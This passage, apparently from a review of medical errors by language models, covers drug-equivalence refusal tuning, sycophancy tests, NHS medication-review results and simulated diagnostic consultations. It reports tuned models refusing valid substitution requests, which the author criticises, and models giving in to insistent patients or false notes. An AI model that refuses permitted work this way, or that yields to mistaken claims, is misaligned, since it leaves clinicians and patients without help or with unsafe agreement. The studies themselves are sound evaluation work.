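The tuning also worked on drugs outside the training set. For 100 requests about cancer drugs, refusals rose from 12% to 100% in GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% in Llama 3 8B. The tuned models gave the correct reason 79% and 70% of the time. Results were similar for requests about performers, writers and places. One such request asked the model to tell readers to replace George Orwell's books with those of Eric Arthur Blair, which is Orwell's real name. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

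The drawback was that the models refused some valid requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 requests in which recommending a substitute made sense, half of them based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals, but a model that withholds two in five valid warnings would be a poor tool for a pharmacy. An earlier version of the paper, *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…* (2024), reported that both models fulfilled 20 out of 20.

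The example requests in that version also show a limit of the transfer tests. The names change, but the model is still told that something is dangerous or unavailable and asked to write a note recommending its equivalent. A model could pass by learning to refuse requests of this form, and the model's refusals of valid requests suggest that it partly learned to do this. A stronger test would ask the model which of the two drugs is safer, or have a patient insist over several turns that they differ.

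**Reasoning training.** A model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice a flaw first. In the study by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's three reasoning models kept 83–85% of their diagnoses after four objections, compared with 39–49% for its two other models. On the research questions, the figures were only 12–17% and 8–9%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, a problem Li and colleagues avoided by switching reasoning on and off in the same three models. Reasoning reduced the benevolence bias in all three but did not eliminate it. This is masking at best, as it was for Claude Opus 4.1's word associations.

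The quality of the training examples matters too. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that keeping only medical examples whose reasoning led to the right answer preserved nearly all of a model's accuracy with less training. Selecting examples by difficulty alone, which can work in mathematics, made medical reasoning worse.

**Prompting and output correction.** An instruction changes how a model handles one request but not its weights, so it cannot remove what the model has learned. It can still help a great deal, as it did with GPT-4's false notes. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes a test in which a one-line warning sharply reduced how often chatbots elaborated on invented diseases and symptoms. Longer conversations are harder. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 five-turn dialogues with insistent patients and found that instructions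 against sycophancy helped several models but did not eliminate unsafe agreement.

Li and colleagues corrected the benevolence bias in the output instead. They asked the model each question twice, once with the respondent described and once without, and divided the first set of probabilities by the second raised to a power α. Suppose the model gives the kinder of two options a probability of 60% with the description and 80% without it. With α at 0.5, the corrected probability is (0.6/√0.8)/(0.6/√0.8 + 0.4/√0.2), or about 43%. At that strength, all six kinds of benevolence bias came close to the human level in one model, and the method also worked in two others. At full strength it overcorrected, so users need human answers to choose α well.

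Retrieval, which means searching for reference material and adding it to the prompt, helps most when the model has never learned a fact. In the review of rare diseases, retrieval worked better than fine-tuning for diseases missing from the fine-tuning data. A system can also check a finished answer against reference material, as Alber and colleagues did with a medical database. Neither result shows that retrieval stops a model from giving in to a patient who objects. An error in a trusted source could also end up in the answer, because retrieved text reaches the model as a document, and models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes.

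## Errors in clinical records and simulated consultations

Test questions about drugs that nobody sells or patients without brains can show how a model fails, but not how often it fails with ordinary patients. To measure how often, researchers have to give models real records or simulated patients who reveal information only when asked.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

In a medication review, a clinician checks everything a patient takes for dangerous combinations, wrong doses and missing tests. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on this task in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, using the records of patients in north-west England. The model, which could not look anything up, read each patient's history, listed any problems and proposed an action.

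The researchers chose 300 patients. One hundred had a known prescribing hazard in their records, such as taking methotrexate without folic acid. Another 100 were similar patients with no known hazard. The last 100 also had none, and the model had flagged half of them for action. After the researchers excluded 23 patients, mostly because of faulty data, an experienced clinician graded the model's reviews of the other 277.

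The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients needed a change. The model flagged all 206 but also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71, so it was 95.7% accurate at detecting whether a change was needed. It did much worse at working out what was wrong and what to do. It identified the problems fully correctly in 121 of the 206 patients and proposed the right action for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged, 130 of its 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

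Even the 95.7% is probably too high, because the clinician could see the model's answers while judging them. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, its answers often contradicted each other. They estimate that a new run would match the first for about 88% of patients, and an independent reviewer probably wouldn't agree with the first run much more often than that.

The researchers sorted 178 failures, in 148 patients, by their apparent cause:

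| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information, or missing a hazard | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline that does not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstanding how the health service works | 30 | Urgently starting insulin for a woman who must already get it from a hospital |
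| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Mistaking a heart drug for an opioid |

Factual errors make up 14% of the total. The researchers classify the other 86% as failures to apply knowledge in context, and conclude that how models use their knowledge is a bigger obstacle than what they know.

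These percentages make the division look clearer than it is. In nine of the 51 failures in the first row, the model overlooked a hazard, possibly because it lacked knowledge. The researchers attribute the 30 health-service failures to "a gap in base knowledge". Counting both groups as knowledge failures raises the share from 14% to 36%, still a minority.

The set-up also caused some of the failures. In 54 of them, the model should have gathered more information before recommending a change, but it had no way to ask for any. Its instructions discouraged it from simply referring a patient to a specialist. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their demand for decisive action may have made the model overconfident.

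The researchers judged that 92% of the errors would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One error was potentially severe. The model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a drug that is risky in heart failure, without considering that the patient probably took it to control her heart rate.

### Two tablets that make one dose

One of the patients was a 56-year-old woman with prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug: a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model treated the second prescription as a mistake that gave her too much of the drug, and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. But her intended dose was 3.75 mg a day, which no single tablet provides, so the model's advice would have cut her dose by a third.

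Normand and colleagues suggest that models make such errors because text available for training rarely spells out British prescribing conventions. In this case, however, the prompt included the convention that doctors commonly use duplicate prescriptions to reach a dose that a single one cannot provide. The model still had to add the two strengths and determine that no 3.75 mg tablet exists. It may have lacked information about which strengths pharmacies stock. For another patient, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril, it recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist either.

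The model could not safely ignore every duplicate, because some are real errors, including one it correctly spotted in the record of an 87-year-old man who had been falling. Text about medication safety probably presents duplicates mostly as mistakes, though nobody has checked that text. The model may therefore have given the usual answer where it didn't apply, as models do with altered exam questions.

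A similar error is even harder to explain by missing background knowledge. The model warned of a dangerous duplication in the record of a 95-year-old man who had prescriptions for two drugs of the same type, even though a note in the record explained that he would take one only until the other was back in stock.

Lack of knowledge better explains the model's errors about Monomil XL, a British brand of isosorbide mononitrate, which treats angina. In three patients' records, the model misidentified it as an opioid, a calcium channel blocker or a drug containing clopidogrel. These errors fit the finding that models handle brand names worse than generic ones, but nobody outside OpenAI can count how often the name appears in the model's pretraining text. Normand and colleagues suggest an automatic check against a drug database, which would catch this kind of error whatever its cause.

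### Which patients get worse answers

To test for racial bias, the researchers added a line to each record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black. The model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for all three versions. This suggests that overall quality was similar across the three groups, but it does not show that individual patients got the same advice. A model could do worse for Black patients with one condition and better for those with another without changing the average. The records also consisted mainly of medical codes, so they contained few of the loaded phrases that changed treatment decisions in the study by Huang and colleagues.

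The model did worse with complicated patients. On a score based on the clinician's marks, it averaged 0.83 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. People who take many medicines are usually older and have more illnesses, and the study could not separate the effects of age, illness and number of medicines. Its 277 patients were also too few for a useful comparison of common and rare diseases.

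Adapting a model to medicine made little difference. MedGemma 27B scored 0.239 on the automated version of the test, compared with 0.196 for the general Gemma model of the same size, a gap that could be due to chance. gpt-oss-120b, a general model, scored 0.459, and giving it more time to reason did not improve its score.

A fallible model can still be useful if a clinician makes the decisions. Normand and colleagues describe a trial in 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a system based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' work. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The trial detected no harm from the system's advice, but patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Overall error rates can fall even if errors become more common in one group of patients or in rare diseases. A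 clinic that uses such a system would have to count errors separately for each group to notice such an increase.

### Consultations in which the model has to ask

An exam question contains all the relevant facts, but a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test modelled on medical students' oral exams. The researchers turned published case reports into simulated patients, and physicians reviewed 990 of them. Each model read a short introduction, asked about symptoms and examination findings, and gave a provisional diagnosis. It then ordered tests and gave a final diagnosis. For comparison, they also showed each model the full case at once.

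| Model | Correct after questions and examination | Correct after tests | Correct with the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Every model was at least roughly twice as accurate when given the full case as when it had to gather the facts itself. Chiu and colleagues report that models fixed on their first idea, stopped too early, ordered unnecessary tests and missed urgent conditions. The case reports are public, so part of the gap may also arise because a model recognises a report more easily when it sees the whole text than when it receives a few facts at a time.

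Newer models have the same difficulty in a harder setting. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. The models requested information one item at a time, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%.

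On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Some did not read genetic results, which can determine treatment. Models that gathered more information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69), but asking for more might not have raised a model's score, because better models may be better at both asking and diagnosing.

The researchers also checked the written reasoning of the 17 models that show it in full, and found at least one fault in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The most common faults were ending the search after finding a plausible explanation, settling on a diagnosis too soon, and anchoring, which here means sticking to a first impression. Rates ranged from 1.7% (about 1 in 60 evaluations) for three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% (about 16 in 60) for Qwen3 Next 80B.

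These rates are far lower than the rate of wrong or incomplete diagnoses. Across all 32 models, only 48.7% of diagnoses were fully correct in the first round and 41.6% in the last. Yet 91% of the reasoning passed a threshold for high quality, so a doctor reading it would often have had no warning that the conclusion was incomplete.

Braitsch and colleagues also see anchoring in how the diagnoses changed. Of the 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% were still not fully correct in the last. But 51% of the 307 that were fully correct at first were no longer so by the last round, mostly because it required a more precise answer. In one case, models correctly updated their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but lost marks for not naming the exact subtype. Stricter marking may therefore explain some of the apparent anchoring.

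### Systems that outperform physicians

The best evidence for current systems also comes from simulated consultations. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI "doctors". Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

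*SDBench*, the project's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a set-up in which the system starts with a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A second program answers from the full case and invents a realistic result if the case lacks one, so that a missing result doesn't give the system a clue. A third program grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

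Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result. The journal's cases are published, but the website describes a second set drawn from MIMIC hospital records, which researchers need permission to use. The comparison with physicians is less fair than it looks. The Korean news report *Better Than Doctors* (Park, 2026) cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The benefit to patients is unknown, since the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

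A model has also outperformed physicians on unedited emergency records from that hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. One of the researchers told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026) that the model works with "messy real-world data". The test had only 76 patients, so the difference was about nine patients. The model, o1, is much older than today's best.

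### How a system can be accurate and still fail in a pattern

An overall score can hide a group of cases in which a model usually fails. Suppose that 95% of patients are typical and a model diagnoses 98% of them correctly. The other 5% have a detail that rules out the usual answer, and the model gets only 40% of those right. Its accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

A doctor who is right 90% of the time with both kinds of patient would score five points lower than the model overall but would be far safer for the unusual patients. Those patients, 5% of the total, would account for about 61% of the model's errors. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft's headline figures do not show whether the 17% of hard cases its system missed have anything in common.

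Scores also depend on which part of the job they measure. gpt-oss-120b was 95.7% accurate at flagging patients but got less than half of the reviews fully right. Similarly, HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives, which a doctor needs when the first diagnosis is wrong. Microsoft's test gives credit for finding a disease, and every case in it has one. In the NHS sample, a quarter of the patients needed no change, and a model could do harm by finding a problem anyway.

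The software around a model can also affect its errors. Park describes how the AI doctors in MAI-DxO each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check the proposals, while the system weighs each test's value against its cost. This procedure could counteract the tendency to stop early and stick to a first idea without changing the models. If so, the tendency would return when a clinic used the same model without the panel. Researchers could check this by running the underlying model with and without the panel on Microsoft's published test and comparing which cases each version misses.

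### Did the training text cause these errors?

None of these studies traced an error to training data. Normand and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, because staff often learn local practice from one another and doctors do not write down most of what they know about a patient. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from complete cases, which do not show anyone deciding what to ask. They also note that models generally do worse in longer conversations, which could produce the same failures. Training that rewards quick, confident answers might also contribute.

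If a model makes an error because it lacks a fact, adding the fact to the prompt should prevent the error. In the ramipril case, the prompt explained the convention and the model still made the error. Researchers could repeat the review with a list of available tablet strengths added to the prompt. If the error persisted, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation. Even if the error disappeared, only a training experiment could show that a gap in pretraining had caused it.

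A recent audit found a skew toward the US that could also come from training text. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for advice on 19 mental health cases. The models cited the US Food and Drug Administration in 19.9% of 35,055 answers and other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%. When asked about apps, they recommended Headspace and Calm in every case.

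Flathers and colleagues tried to separate how common a treatment is in the training text from how models judge it by having 29 of the models rate a list of possible treatments for the same cases. Of the 621 options that models often recommended, 537 had a positive average rating, so models were not simply naming familiar treatments that they would otherwise rate poorly. But the ratings and recommendations come from the same training, so a product that is common in the training text could do well on both. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish this effect from the effects of later training or of companies' efforts to promote their products.

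The models' references to the American regulator may not reflect a skew. Every request came from a US account, was written in American English and mentioned no country, so an American answer was a reasonable guess. Asking the same questions about a patient in Manchester would show whether the models switch to British authorities.
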